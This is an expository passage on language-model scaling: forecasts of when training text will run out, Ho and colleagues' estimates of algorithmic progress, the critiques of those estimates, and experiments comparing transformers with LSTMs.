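Heavier use of text raised the question of when it would run out. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) predicted that high-quality text would run out within a few years. The team later said the predicted date was 2024, while Fortune (2024) reported it as 2026. The prediction assumed a stock of about 10 trillion high-quality tokens, half of it from curated sources such as books and scientific papers.

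In their 2024 revision, Villalobos and colleagues raised the estimate to 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They started from about 510 trillion tokens on the part of the web that search engines index, judged that developers could use 10% to 40% of it, and then allowed for training on the same text more than once. They raised the estimate because of findings that carefully filtered web pages could be as useful as curated text and that models could go through the same text several times with little harm.

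They now expected developers to use the full stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. Training every model on 5 times as many tokens per parameter as Chinchilla's rule recommends would bring the date forward to 2027, and training on 100 times as many would bring it forward to 2025.

The 2022 forecast underestimated the total supply. The largest training set in Epoch AI's table, which runs to July 2025, is an estimated 29 trillion tokens, about a tenth of the estimated supply. The two entries for 2025 are no larger than the biggest from 2024, although training sets had previously grown by a factor of 2.4 a year. Some leading developers don't publish their token counts, so the true maximum may be higher.

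The shortage of good text came sooner. In November 2026 Huang and colleagues wrote that high-quality text, rather than compute, now limits pretraining. The two findings are compatible, because most web text is poor and developers can run short of the best text long before they have used all of the rest.

### Repeated and synthetic text

The simplest way to stretch a limited corpus is to train on it again. A widely used formula, which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced in 2023, assumes that each further pass adds less than the one before and that the total approaches a ceiling. With Huang and colleagues' constants, for a corpus of 100 tokens per parameter, four passes are worth about 3.7 passes over fresh text. If the formula still holds for many more passes, forty are worth fewer than 15 fresh ones, and no number is worth more than about 16.

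Under more extreme conditions, repeating text makes models worse. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes experiments with only 200 million tokens of text and models of 300 million parameters or more. After enough passes the loss began to rise, which is impossible under the formula. Larger models helped little, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) concludes that the common rule of four passes suits only models of around 3 billion parameters trained near Chinchilla's ratio. It recommends fewer passes for larger models and for those trained on more text per parameter.

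Changes to the model can also reduce how much text it needs. Huang and colleagues tested an altered transformer that feeds its final internal state for each token into the processing of the next. In a single pass over 50 tokens per parameter, it needed 16% to 20% less text to match an ordinary transformer of the same size. But a slightly larger ordinary transformer reached a lower loss with the same training compute and text, so the altered design is better only when the developer needs to keep the model small.

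Another possibility is to train on synthetic text, meaning text written by a language model. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues thought this had reliably helped only in narrow fields such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. They also noted that models trained repeatedly on their own output can start to produce less varied and less accurate text.

By 2025 some developers were having models rewrite good human text, which carries less risk than generating text from scratch. Moonshot AI did this for Kimi K2 with material on mathematics and general knowledge, and it worked better than repeating the originals, according to the forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*. But *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* finds that repeated, paraphrased and model-generated text all become less effective as scale increases. A technique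 that saves a lot of human text in a small experiment may therefore save much less in the largest training runs, where the shortage is greatest.

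## A statistical study of 231 language models

GPT-3 and Chinchilla each allow a comparison between a few models from one or two companies. Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI or MIT, made the first broad attempt to estimate how much different factors contributed to a decade of progress in language models. They collected published results and fitted a single formula to all of them. Their preprint appeared in March 2024, and a revised version with several changed figures appeared at the NeurIPS conference that December.

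### The models and the tests

The team gathered more than 400 models from about 200 papers and tested 25 of the models itself. The formula requires each model's perplexity on a test text, publication date, number of parameters and training corpus size. All four were available for 231 models, published between 2012 and 2023. Of these, 103 were transformers, and most of the others were recurrent networks such as LSTMs. To keep a few papers from dominating, the main fit used at most three models from each, which excluded about 50 of the 231.

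The study uses three test texts: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both made from Wikipedia articles, and the older Penn Treebank. Researchers have reported perplexity on them for many years, so a small network from 2012 can be compared with a large transformer from 2023. The study covers only pretraining, so it leaves out gains from instruction tuning and better prompts.

### A scaling law in which methods improve every year

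Ho and colleagues started from the Chinchilla formula. They dropped E, the loss of a perfect predictor, because their data could not pin it down, and multiplied both the parameters and the text by a factor that grows every year:

L = A / (N × e^(rt))^α + B / (D × e^(st))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, r is the yearly growth rate of parameter efficiency and s is the yearly growth rate of data efficiency. If s is 0.7, for example, a billion tokens lower the loss as much as two billion did a year earlier, because e^0.7 is about 2. Of the constants, only A and B differ between the three test texts.

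The team compared about 90 variants by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. The variant they chose accounted for about 91% of the variation in the held-out losses.

The preprint estimates that, with model size and corpus held fixed, a year of better methods lowered the formula's parameter term by 0.4% and its text term by 3.6%. The exponents were α = 0.068 for parameters and β = 0.040 for text. To get the same reductions from scale alone, a developer would need e^(0.004/0.068), or 1.06, times as many parameters and e^(0.036/0.040), or 2.46, times as much text. Since C ≈ 6ND, compute would have to grow by a factor of 1.06 × 2.46, or about 2.6. At this rate, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.7 months.

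To measure the uncertainty, the team repeated the fit on 100 random resamples of the data. The median halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

The two efficiency rates are much less certain than their sum. Neither is statistically distinguishable from zero, but resamples that give a high estimate for one give a low estimate for the other. Anson Ho, one of the study's two lead authors, wrote for Epoch AI in 2026 that small changes to the fitting procedure could move most of the gain from data efficiency to parameter efficiency.

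For the conference version, Ho and colleagues corrected errors in the data and changed how they combined the results of different formulas.

| | March 2024 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Halving time, preferred formula | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 months (2.4 to 14.8) |
| Halving time, several formulas combined | 7.8 months (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 months (0.9 to 24.6) |
| Compute-equivalent gain from the transformer | 7.2 (3.3 to 45.7) | 9.6 (4.3 to 34.5) |
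| Compute saved by Chinchilla's rule, for a model the size of PaLM | 4-fold | 1.6-fold |

These are 95% intervals, except for the transformer's in December, which is a 90% interval. Ho and colleagues' main estimate was still a halving time of about 8 months, or close to a threefold fall in required compute each year, but its 90% interval now ran from about 2 to 22 months. The estimated saving from Chinchilla's rule changed much more, falling below the preprint's lower bound of twofold.

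### From a halving time to a 22,000-fold gain

At one halving every 7.5 months, the compute needed for a given level of performance would halve 14.4 times in the nine years from 2014 to 2023, a reduction of about 22,000-fold. By this extrapolation, a developer using 2014 methods would have needed 22,000 times as much compute to match 2023 methods. Ho and colleagues compare this with a roughly millionfold rise in the compute that developers used. Multiplying the two gives a rise of about 22-billion-fold in effective compute. Physical compute contributed 6 of the roughly 10.3 orders of magnitude, or 58%.

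Nobody has observed a 22,000-fold gain, and the dataset contains no gain of even 10,000-fold, partly because developers in the early years did not train models with very large amounts of compute. Small differences in the halving time also lead to very large differences in the total gain over nine years. The preprint's interval runs from 4.5 months, which implies a 17-million-fold gain and would put the share of physical compute at 45%, to 14.3 months, which implies a gain of about 190-fold and a share of 73%.

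As a more direct check, the team looked for later models that matched an earlier one's perplexity with less compute. For two earlier transformers, Megatron-LM and ALiBi, the compute needed halved every 11.7 and 16.6 months respectively. Both rates are slower than the formula's central estimate but within its wide interval. This check is also limited, because few later models have both a similar perplexity and a known amount of compute.

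### Dividing the credit between pairs of models

Ho and colleagues also used the Shapley value to divide the fall in perplexity between pairs of models. With four factors there are 24 possible orders to average. The preprint gave these shares, among others:

| Earlier model | Later model | Parameter scaling | Data scaling | Parameter efficiency | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 12.7% | 46.5% | 4.9% | 35.9% |
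| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 48.6% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 16.8% |
| LSTM, 2016 | Transformer, 2018 | 79.3% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 18.1% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-2 | 48.7% | 46.3% | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 56.8% | 35.9% | 0.8% | 6.4% |
| Transformer, 2018 | Gopher | 56.1% | 31.1% | 1.5% | 11.3% |

Scale accounts for 92.7% of the predicted fall in perplexity from the 2018 transformer to GPT-3, and software progress for 7.2%. Within scale, 56.8% comes from more parameters and 35.9% from a larger corpus. Within software progress, 0.8% comes from using each parameter more efficiently and 6.4% from using each token more efficiently. The conference version gives 63.1% for parameters, 29.7% for data and 7.4% for data efficiency. It omits the column for parameter efficiency because the values were almost always zero.

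The software share is far below the 42% that software contributed to effective compute between 2014 and 2023, partly because the period is shorter. The table dates GPT-3 to 2021, and three years of halving every 8.4 months give only a 20-fold gain, while the number of parameters and the amount of text each grew by much more. The software share is also a share of the fall in perplexity, whereas the 42% is a share of the rise in effective compute.

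The efficiency columns depend on the models' dates, not on how OpenAI or DeepMind built them. In the formula, any two models from the same month have equally good methods, so the 7.2% estimates the contribution of three years of average progress at that scale. For the same reason, the 20.8% for software in the row from the LSTM to the transformer represents two years of average progress and includes nothing extra for the change of architecture.

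Ho and colleagues estimate that scaling accounted for 60% to 95% of the progress between the pairs of models they compared. Software's share was largest in the early years, at 41% between 2012 and 2016. They think it shrank because developers began to spend much more on compute. If progress in methods had slowed after the transformer, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance should have taken longer to halve, but they estimate that it halved slightly faster after 2018 than before.

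### The transformer's own contribution

To estimate the architecture's effect separately, the team added a term that multiplies the loss of every transformer by the same fraction. The estimated loss was 4.6% lower for transformers than for other networks with the same parameters, text and date. Because loss falls slowly with compute in this formula, an older architecture would need 7.2 times as much compute to match a transformer, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Measured in orders of magnitude, the transformer accounted for about a fifth of the 22,000-fold gain, or nearly two years of progress.

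Because the fraction is constant, the estimated advantage barely grows with scale, rising from a factor of 6.6 for a model trained with 10²² FLOP to 7.2 for one trained with a thousand times as much. Experiments that train both kinds of network at several sizes instead show the advantage widening with scale, and *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* uses them to explain most of a gain as large as 22,000-fold.

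The length of the test passages matters too, because transformers make better use of long passages than recurrent networks do. The team did not control for length, but it roughly estimates that longer passages lowered the loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as all software progress did.

The figure of 7.2 may also be too low because the study gives compute all the credit for larger training budgets. If the transformer made it worthwhile to spend a hundred times more on training, some of that credit belongs to the architecture.

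### Better text and other complications

The formula cannot distinguish a better algorithm from a better corpus. If two models have equally large corpora and the newer one has a lower loss, the fit counts the improvement as greater data efficiency, whatever the cause. In an example Ho and colleagues cite, other researchers rebuilt a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 model and added Wikipedia and other high-quality sources to its training text without increasing the total amount. Perplexity on WikiText fell from 8.27 to 5.59. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of software progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so this change of text alone matched nearly four years of progress. Part of the improvement must come from training on the same kind of text as the test, since WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles. A later section covers the argument that better data account for most of the measured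 gain.

The result also depends on how the training text is counted. The main analysis uses the size of the corpus, regardless of how many times a model went through it. When Ho and colleagues counted every token processed in training, the halving time fell from 6.1 months to 3.0 (95% interval: 0.9 to 22). When they gave repeated text less weight, it was 3.4 months. Both alternative estimates exclude about 100 models whose number of passes through the corpus is unknown.

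Because training budgets grew as methods improved, the data contain no 2014 recurrent network trained on a 2023 budget, and the performance of such a network has to be extrapolated from the fit. Many of the results would also be consistent with methods improving faster and scale mattering less than estimated.

### Whitfill's objection

A separate problem is that the formula gives all developers in the same year equally good methods, which is untrue. Whitfill (2025) showed in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this can bias the result if developers with better methods also choose different amounts of text or compute.

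The study could overestimate software progress if companies with good methods build leading models from moderate corpora and don't collect larger ones, while their competitors need huge corpora to keep up. Models trained on little text would then do surprisingly well in the data, and extra text would seem to help less than it really does. This would make the fitted exponent β too low. Since the rate of progress in data efficiency is the yearly improvement divided by β, the estimated rate would be too high.

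The bias can also make software progress look too slow. If the companies with the best methods also have the largest corpora, the fit attributes some of the benefit of their methods to the text. Whitfill simulated both cases with the dates and corpus sizes from the study, setting the true rate of progress at 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between corpus size and the quality of methods produced an estimate of 16.5%, and −0.5 produced 93%. The exact figures depend on how much the simulated developers differ.

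Some evidence suggests that the actual bias makes progress look too fast. Experiments that keep the methods fixed and vary only the scale give a β of about 0.37, while the study's preprint gives about 0.04. Dividing by a β nine times too small would overstate the growth rate about ninefold, although Whitfill calls this only a first-pass estimate. Because growth compounds, a ninth of the rate would reduce the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold.

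The exponents 0.37 and 0.04 are not directly comparable, however, because the experimental exponent describes only the loss above the floor E, whereas the study's formula has no floor. Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, training a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens instead of 1 billion lowers its loss from 3.67 to 3.07. A formula without a floor would describe that fall with an exponent of only about 0.08, even with no change in methods. When Ho and colleagues added a floor to their own formula, the exponents barely changed, but the fitted floor was zero for WikiText-103 and close to zero for Penn Treebank, so their check doesn't settle whether the missing floor explains the difference.

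Another explanation they give for the low exponents is the range of compute in their data. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, and in that range a law with Kaplan and colleagues' small exponent looks much like one with Chinchilla's larger exponents.

The full ninefold correction is also hard to reconcile with the direct comparisons. It would mean that the compute needed for a given loss halves only about every six years, while the compute needed to match Megatron-LM or ALiBi halved in 12 to 17 months. Those comparisons also involve different developers, so the objection can apply to them too, but they do not depend on β.

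In the 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho accepted that the assumption of equal methods was false and called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho still thinks the compute needed for a given level of performance falls severalfold each year, because several different methods suggest such a rate. For example, gpt-oss-20b, a small model OpenAI released in 2025, took about the same training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, which implies a two- to fivefold gain a year. In 2025, Whitfill and two co-authors published a statistical estimate that also came to threefold a year, with an interval from 2 to 40.

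### Later estimates of the yearly rate

More recent estimates use scores on many benchmarks instead of the loss, so they include some of the gains from post-training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, studied models that led the field when they were released. Aaron Scher, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), asked how little compute others would later need to reach the same level. Anson Ho's figure in the essay for Epoch AI is a judgement based on all the available evidence.

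| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in the compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss after pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold (1.5 to 64) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmark capability of leading models | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Scher | Catching up with a level already reached, 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | All training, including the stages after pretraining | 10-fold (2 to 50) |

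The interval in the first row is wider than the published one because Epoch AI recalculated it with updated data.

Single benchmarks are hard to use for comparing models over many years because models often go from failing a test to scoring nearly perfectly within a year or two. *Rosetta Stone* therefore combines 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, so that a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it keeps up to date.

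Capability on this scale rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

A higher b means a model gets more capability from the same compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated k only within families of models that Meta had trained with the same methods and data but different amounts of compute. This partly answers Whitfill's objection, because differences in methods cannot distort the slope within a family. On average, k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which had the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

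The weak point is k, which the team estimated from only 12 models. The Llama 2 family alone would give a fourfold yearly gain and the Llama 3.1 family a 20-fold one, and the team found no convincing reason for the difference. They left out models known to have learned from a larger model's output. As in the 2024 study, they assumed that a better method helps equally at every scale, because they had too little data to test this.

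Scher's method uses no such formula. For each level of performance on a combined benchmark index, it finds each model that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and draws a line through these models. The compute required falls 16-fold a year on the median line. The average weighted towards levels with better data is 57-fold, or roughly 60-fold in the headline. Scher's forecast for the following year was lower, at 20-fold with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

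Catching up can be much faster than progress at the frontier. A developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, and researchers normally count only the small model's compute. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. This saves compute for later developers, but it does not show how much better a new leading model would be on a fixed budget.

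Critics objected that some of the lines begin with unusually inefficient models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 used very large amounts of compute, and many people in the field believe this made up for weaker methods. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a week after Grok 3, and it reached the same level with far less estimated compute, but methods had not improved that much in a week. Leaving out both inefficient models lowers the weighted average only from 57 to 44, and the median stays at 16, so they are not the main cause of the high result. The method is still unreliable at individual levels. About a month after Grok 4's release, GPT-5 matched it with roughly a fifth of the compute, and Epoch AI points out that this would imply a yearly gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million.

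Training compute grows fivefold a year, so whether compute or software appears to contribute more depends on which of these rates is right. If software improves threefold a year, it accounts for 41% of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. At Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, it accounts for 59%, and at the two ends of Ho's interval, 30% and 71%.

A tenfold yearly gain is also hard to reconcile with how little model designs have changed. It would mean a roughly millionfold improvement between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later and is still a transformer. In the essay for Epoch AI, Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could explain such a gain and suggests that much of it came from better data and from a few methods that help more at larger scale.

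## The transformer tested against the network it replaced

Ho and colleagues estimated that an older network would need about seven times as much compute to match a transformer, and their formula kept this advantage almost constant at every scale. Other researchers have compared the two kinds of network directly, and in the broadest comparison the transformer's advantage grows with compute. Some of the progress from larger training runs therefore depended on the change in architecture.

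### How attention works

In the unfinished sentence "The dog that chased the cats was", the verb belongs with "dog", although "cats" is nearer. An LSTM updates its summary several times between "dog" and "was", whereas a transformer compares "was" with each earlier word directly.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, represented each token in their smaller model by a list of 512 numbers. From this list, an attention layer computes three shorter lists, called the query, the key and the value. Queries and keys determine how relevant one token is to another, and values carry the information that passes between them. For each token, the layer then takes four steps:

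1. Multiply the token's query by another token's key, number by number, and add up the products. Repeating this for every token in the passage gives each one a score.
2. Divide the scores by the square root of the key's length.
3. Turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.
4. Add up the tokens' values in proportion to these weights.

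In matrix form, with one row for each token and d for the length of a key, the whole calculation is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Each key in the 2017 model has 64 numbers, so the layer divides the scores by 8, the square root of 64. For example, if "was" has scores of 24 with "dog", 8 with "chased" and 0 with "cats", and we ignore the other words, the division gives 3, 1 and 0. The weights are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the result for "was" consists mostly of information from "dog". Without the division, "dog" would get a weight within about a ten-millionth of 1. Weights that extreme barely respond to small changes in the parameters, which would slow training.

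Each layer runs eight of these calculations side by side, with different parameters, so one can connect a verb to its subject while another connects a pronoun to a name. A small network then processes each token's list separately. Attention by itself ignores word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of numbers to each token to mark its position. When the model has to predict the next token, the program sets the weights of all later tokens to zero so that the model can't copy the answer.

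### Why chips can process a whole passage at once

The full text is available during training, so in principle a model can train on predicting every token of a passage at the same time. An LSTM can't do this, because each of its layers takes 1,000 consecutive steps to process 1,000 tokens. Modern chips are fast because they do thousands of calculations at once, so a long chain of small steps leaves much of a chip idle.

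In an attention layer, no token's result depends on another token's result from the same layer, so the chip can compute all the queries, keys, scores and weighted sums in a few large matrix multiplications. The layers still run one after another, but the number of steps no longer depends on the length of the passage. This benefit applies to training and to reading a prompt, but a trained transformer still writes one token at a time.

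Attention also shortens the path between distant tokens. In an LSTM, information from the first token passes through 999 updates before it reaches the thousandth, and the corrections made in training travel back the same way. In an attention layer, the path is always one step, which makes long-range connections easier to learn.

The drawback is that an attention layer has to compare every token with every other. For n tokens, each represented by d numbers, the number of operations grows in proportion to n²d in an attention layer and nd² in a recurrent layer. Attention therefore needs roughly a tenth as many operations as recurrence for a sentence of 50 tokens with 512 numbers each, but roughly twelve times as many for 100,000 tokens with 8,000 numbers each.

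A compute-equivalent gain normally leaves out the benefit of working in parallel, because a count of operations doesn't measure how long they take. If an LSTM and a transformer each use 10²⁰ FLOP, their compute counts as equal even if the LSTM occupies the chips for far longer.

### The translation results of 2017

Vaswani and colleagues built the transformer for translation and trained it on 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs and 36 million English-French pairs. Its main recurrent rival was GNMT, a Google system. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) describes a version with eight LSTM layers to process the source sentence and eight to produce the translation. Another rival, ConvS2S, used convolutions, which combine each token with its near neighbours. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained models.

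| System | German, BLEU | German, FLOP | French, BLEU | French, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.5 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| GNMT, ensemble | 26.3 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 41.2 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, small | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

In translation into German, the large transformer used the same compute as a single GNMT model and scored 3.8 points higher. The small transformer scored 2.7 points higher than GNMT with a seventh of the compute, so its compute-equivalent gain was at least 7. In translation into French, the small transformer scored slightly below GNMT with about a fortieth of the compute, while the large one beat a GNMT ensemble that had used nearly 50 times as much compute. The small model took 12 hours to train on one machine with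 eight chips, and the large one took three and a half days.

These compute figures are training time multiplied by the number of chips and their estimated speed. Time that a chip spent waiting counts as compute, so this comparison, unlike most, includes some of the benefit of working in parallel. Parallel processing does not explain the transformer's whole advantage, because ConvS2S can also process all the tokens of a sentence at once, and the small transformer beat it on German with about a third of the compute.

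Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, calculated how much compute the transformer had used by the time it matched earlier systems. On English to French, the small transformer reached the level of Seq2Seq, an LSTM system from 2014, after about 20% of its training. Seq2Seq had used 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the saving was:

4.0 × 10¹⁹ / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 61

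The same calculation for GNMT, which the large transformer matched after 68% of its training, gives a factor of 9. The 61-fold figure covers three years in which researchers also improved LSTMs, including by adding attention, which GNMT had. The factor of 9 is therefore the better measure of what developers gained by dropping the recurrent network and keeping only attention, although it too includes a year of other changes.

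### The LSTM falls behind later in the passage

The first careful comparison for GPT-style language models is in the 2020 scaling-law paper. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs on the same text as their transformers, in passages of the same length, usually 1,024 tokens, and compared networks with equal numbers of parameters. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but predicted later tokens less accurately.

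This is expected, because an LSTM keeps what it has read in a summary of fixed size. It has little to remember after ten words, but after a thousand it has lost details that a transformer can still look up. Kaplan and colleagues also found that larger transformers improved faster as the passage went on, which suggests that they picked up its patterns more quickly. Few-shot learning depends on this ability to use earlier text, since the examples in a prompt help only if the model can still draw on them when it answers.

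Since the networks had equal numbers of parameters rather than equal compute, the comparison doesn't give a compute-equivalent gain.

### Changing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find which inventions could account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. They started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, about a fifty-thousandth of GPT-3's size. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That loss is high, and a modern transformer reaches it with only about 10¹⁵ FLOP.

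| Newer component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each calculation in a layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| The optimizer AdamW instead of the older SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer function inside the feed-forward network | 1.17 |
| A simpler formula for the rescaling | 1.09 |
| A newer learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

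Each of these changes saves less than half of the compute. Papers that introduce a component usually report larger gains than later papers that compare several components, and Gundlach and colleagues also measured smaller gains.

The changes also saved less compute together than the product of their separate gains. The team undid four changes at once to build a "retro" transformer in the style of 2017. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version needs 3.55 times less compute than the retro one, but the measured factor was only 1.33. From an LSTM to the modern transformer, the predicted factor was 21.7 and the measured one was 7.9. The measured factors come from curves fitted to many runs and are rough, since individual training runs gave 2.7 and 5.9, but those figures are also below the predictions.

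Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a network are suited to one another, and compare swapping in an older part to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car would run worse than either a Model T or a modern car with its own engine, so this test exaggerates how much the engine alone has improved. Anyone who adds up published gains to explain years of progress is likely to make the same error.

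The team did not test every kind of improvement, so it took some gains from other papers: about 2x for mixtures of experts, 3x for better datasets and 1.6x for better tokenizers. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives a total gain of about 76x for small models. The 22,000x gain to be explained is 290 times larger.

### An advantage that grows with compute

The team next tested whether the gains stay the same in larger models. It trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, all on 128-token passages from C4, a public collection of web pages. It used 40 tokens per parameter so that no model stopped training before reaching its best performance, and it tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture. The final runs took three days on eight chips.

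The best loss at each amount of compute followed a curve of the form

L = 1.9 + A / C^α

where 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid. The fitted values were:

| Network | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Transformer in the style of 2017 | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The exponent α sets how quickly the loss falls as compute rises. The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the small changes between 2017 and 2023 mostly changed the compute needed to reach a given loss by about the same factor at every scale. The LSTM's exponent is clearly lower, so the gain from switching to transformers grows with compute.

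The growth of the advantage follows from the formula. If an LSTM with compute C₁ and a transformer with compute C₂ have the same loss, then

39.7 / C₁^0.067 = 74.9 / C₂^0.089

Solving for C₁ shows that it grows in proportion to C₂^(0.089/0.067), or C₂^1.33. The transformer's compute-equivalent gain, C₁ / C₂, therefore grows in proportion to C₂^0.33, so it roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

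The modern transformer has a 7.9-fold advantage over the LSTM at a loss of 5.3, and a 29-fold advantage at a lower loss that the experiments could still reach. Beyond that point, the team extrapolates an advantage of about 77-fold for the training budgets of 2017 and 352-fold for those of 2023, which it takes to be 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

The 77-fold saving is far larger than the ninefold saving over GNMT that Hernandez and Brown found. The two studies compared the transformer with different LSTMs, on different tasks. GNMT was a large system with attention, whereas Gundlach and colleagues used a plain single-layer network of a kind researchers could have built in 2012. Their figures therefore measure the transformer's gain over a basic LSTM, not over the best recurrent system Google had when it switched.

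### From 352 to 3,360

To get a total for 2012 to 2023, the team multiplied three factors: 352 for the transformer, 3.7 for Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute between parameters and text, and 2.6 for improvements that help equally at every scale. The product is about 3,360, equivalent to slightly more than doubling each year.

Since the factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues divide the credit by orders of magnitude:

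log₁₀ 352 / log₁₀ 3,360 = 2.55 / 3.53 ≈ 72%

By this measure the transformer accounts for 72% of the gain. Chinchilla's rule, which also helps more at larger scales, brings the total to 88%. The other inventions in the calculation account for the remaining 12%.

The boundary between the first two factors depends partly on how they are defined. To get the figure of 352, the team assumes that developers divided compute as Kaplan and colleagues had recommended. If developers had used the better division from the start, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would be 352 × 3.7, or about 1,300.

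The total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000. It leaves out the gains from better text, estimated at 3 times, and better tokenizers, estimated at 1.6 times. If those gains still held at this scale and multiplied fully, the total would rise to about 16,000, but the earlier experiments give reason to doubt that they would multiply fully.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for small models, at 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the improvements together may reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 20. That is less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would bring in ten years. A university group that trains small models has therefore gained much less from the last decade of research than a company that trains the largest ones.

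### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

According to the fitted curves, an LSTM would need more than 10²⁵ FLOP to match a 2023 transformer. The largest LSTM in the experiments used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the curve has to hold for another eight orders of magnitude. In the essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho called such extrapolation heroic and noted that the dependence on scale might change with scale. Ho still thinks the paper is the most direct evidence that scale-dependent improvements explain much of the measured progress.

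The estimated total has changed considerably between versions of the paper. In the first version, the transformer's advantage was 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the extrapolated total was over 20,000. In the current version, the gains in the small experiments are slightly larger, at 7.9 and 29, but the total is only about a sixth as large. Part of the drop comes from the choice of year, because the first total was for 2025 budgets. Extending the estimate to 2 × 10²³ FLOP with the current exponents would raise it only to about 8,000, so the rest of the drop, a factor of about 2.5, comes from revisions to the experiments and fits. Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives another total, 6,930.

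The first total seemed to confirm Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 almost exactly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, described this match as puzzling even then, because the calculation left out improvements that must have contributed something, such as those that made it practical to process long passages.

Gundlach and colleagues' own sensitivity test also shows that the ranking of the causes is much more secure than the size of the total gain. They made the difference between the exponents of the LSTM and the transformer a quarter larger or smaller, while keeping the predicted losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP unchanged. The total gain then ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponents without holding those losses fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but that test is too harsh because it also spoils the fit to the runs they had measured. In every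 case, the transformer and Chinchilla's rule together accounted for most of the gain.

A second doubt is that the LSTMs may have been trained with poor settings. Engineers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, but hardly anyone has studied how to scale up LSTMs. Suitable settings removed most of the disadvantage of training transformers with the optimizer SGD, which researchers had long believed was inherently bad for them. Better settings might also help large LSTMs and make their scaling curve steeper. Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size failed for a related reason, because distortions in the results from their smallest models carried over into their predictions for much larger ones.

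Gundlach and colleagues checked some alternatives. A two-layer LSTM did worse than a single-layer one, and so did an LSTM trained with dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. They could also compare their transformer exponent of 0.093 with the 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues had found, but no similar check exists for the LSTM.

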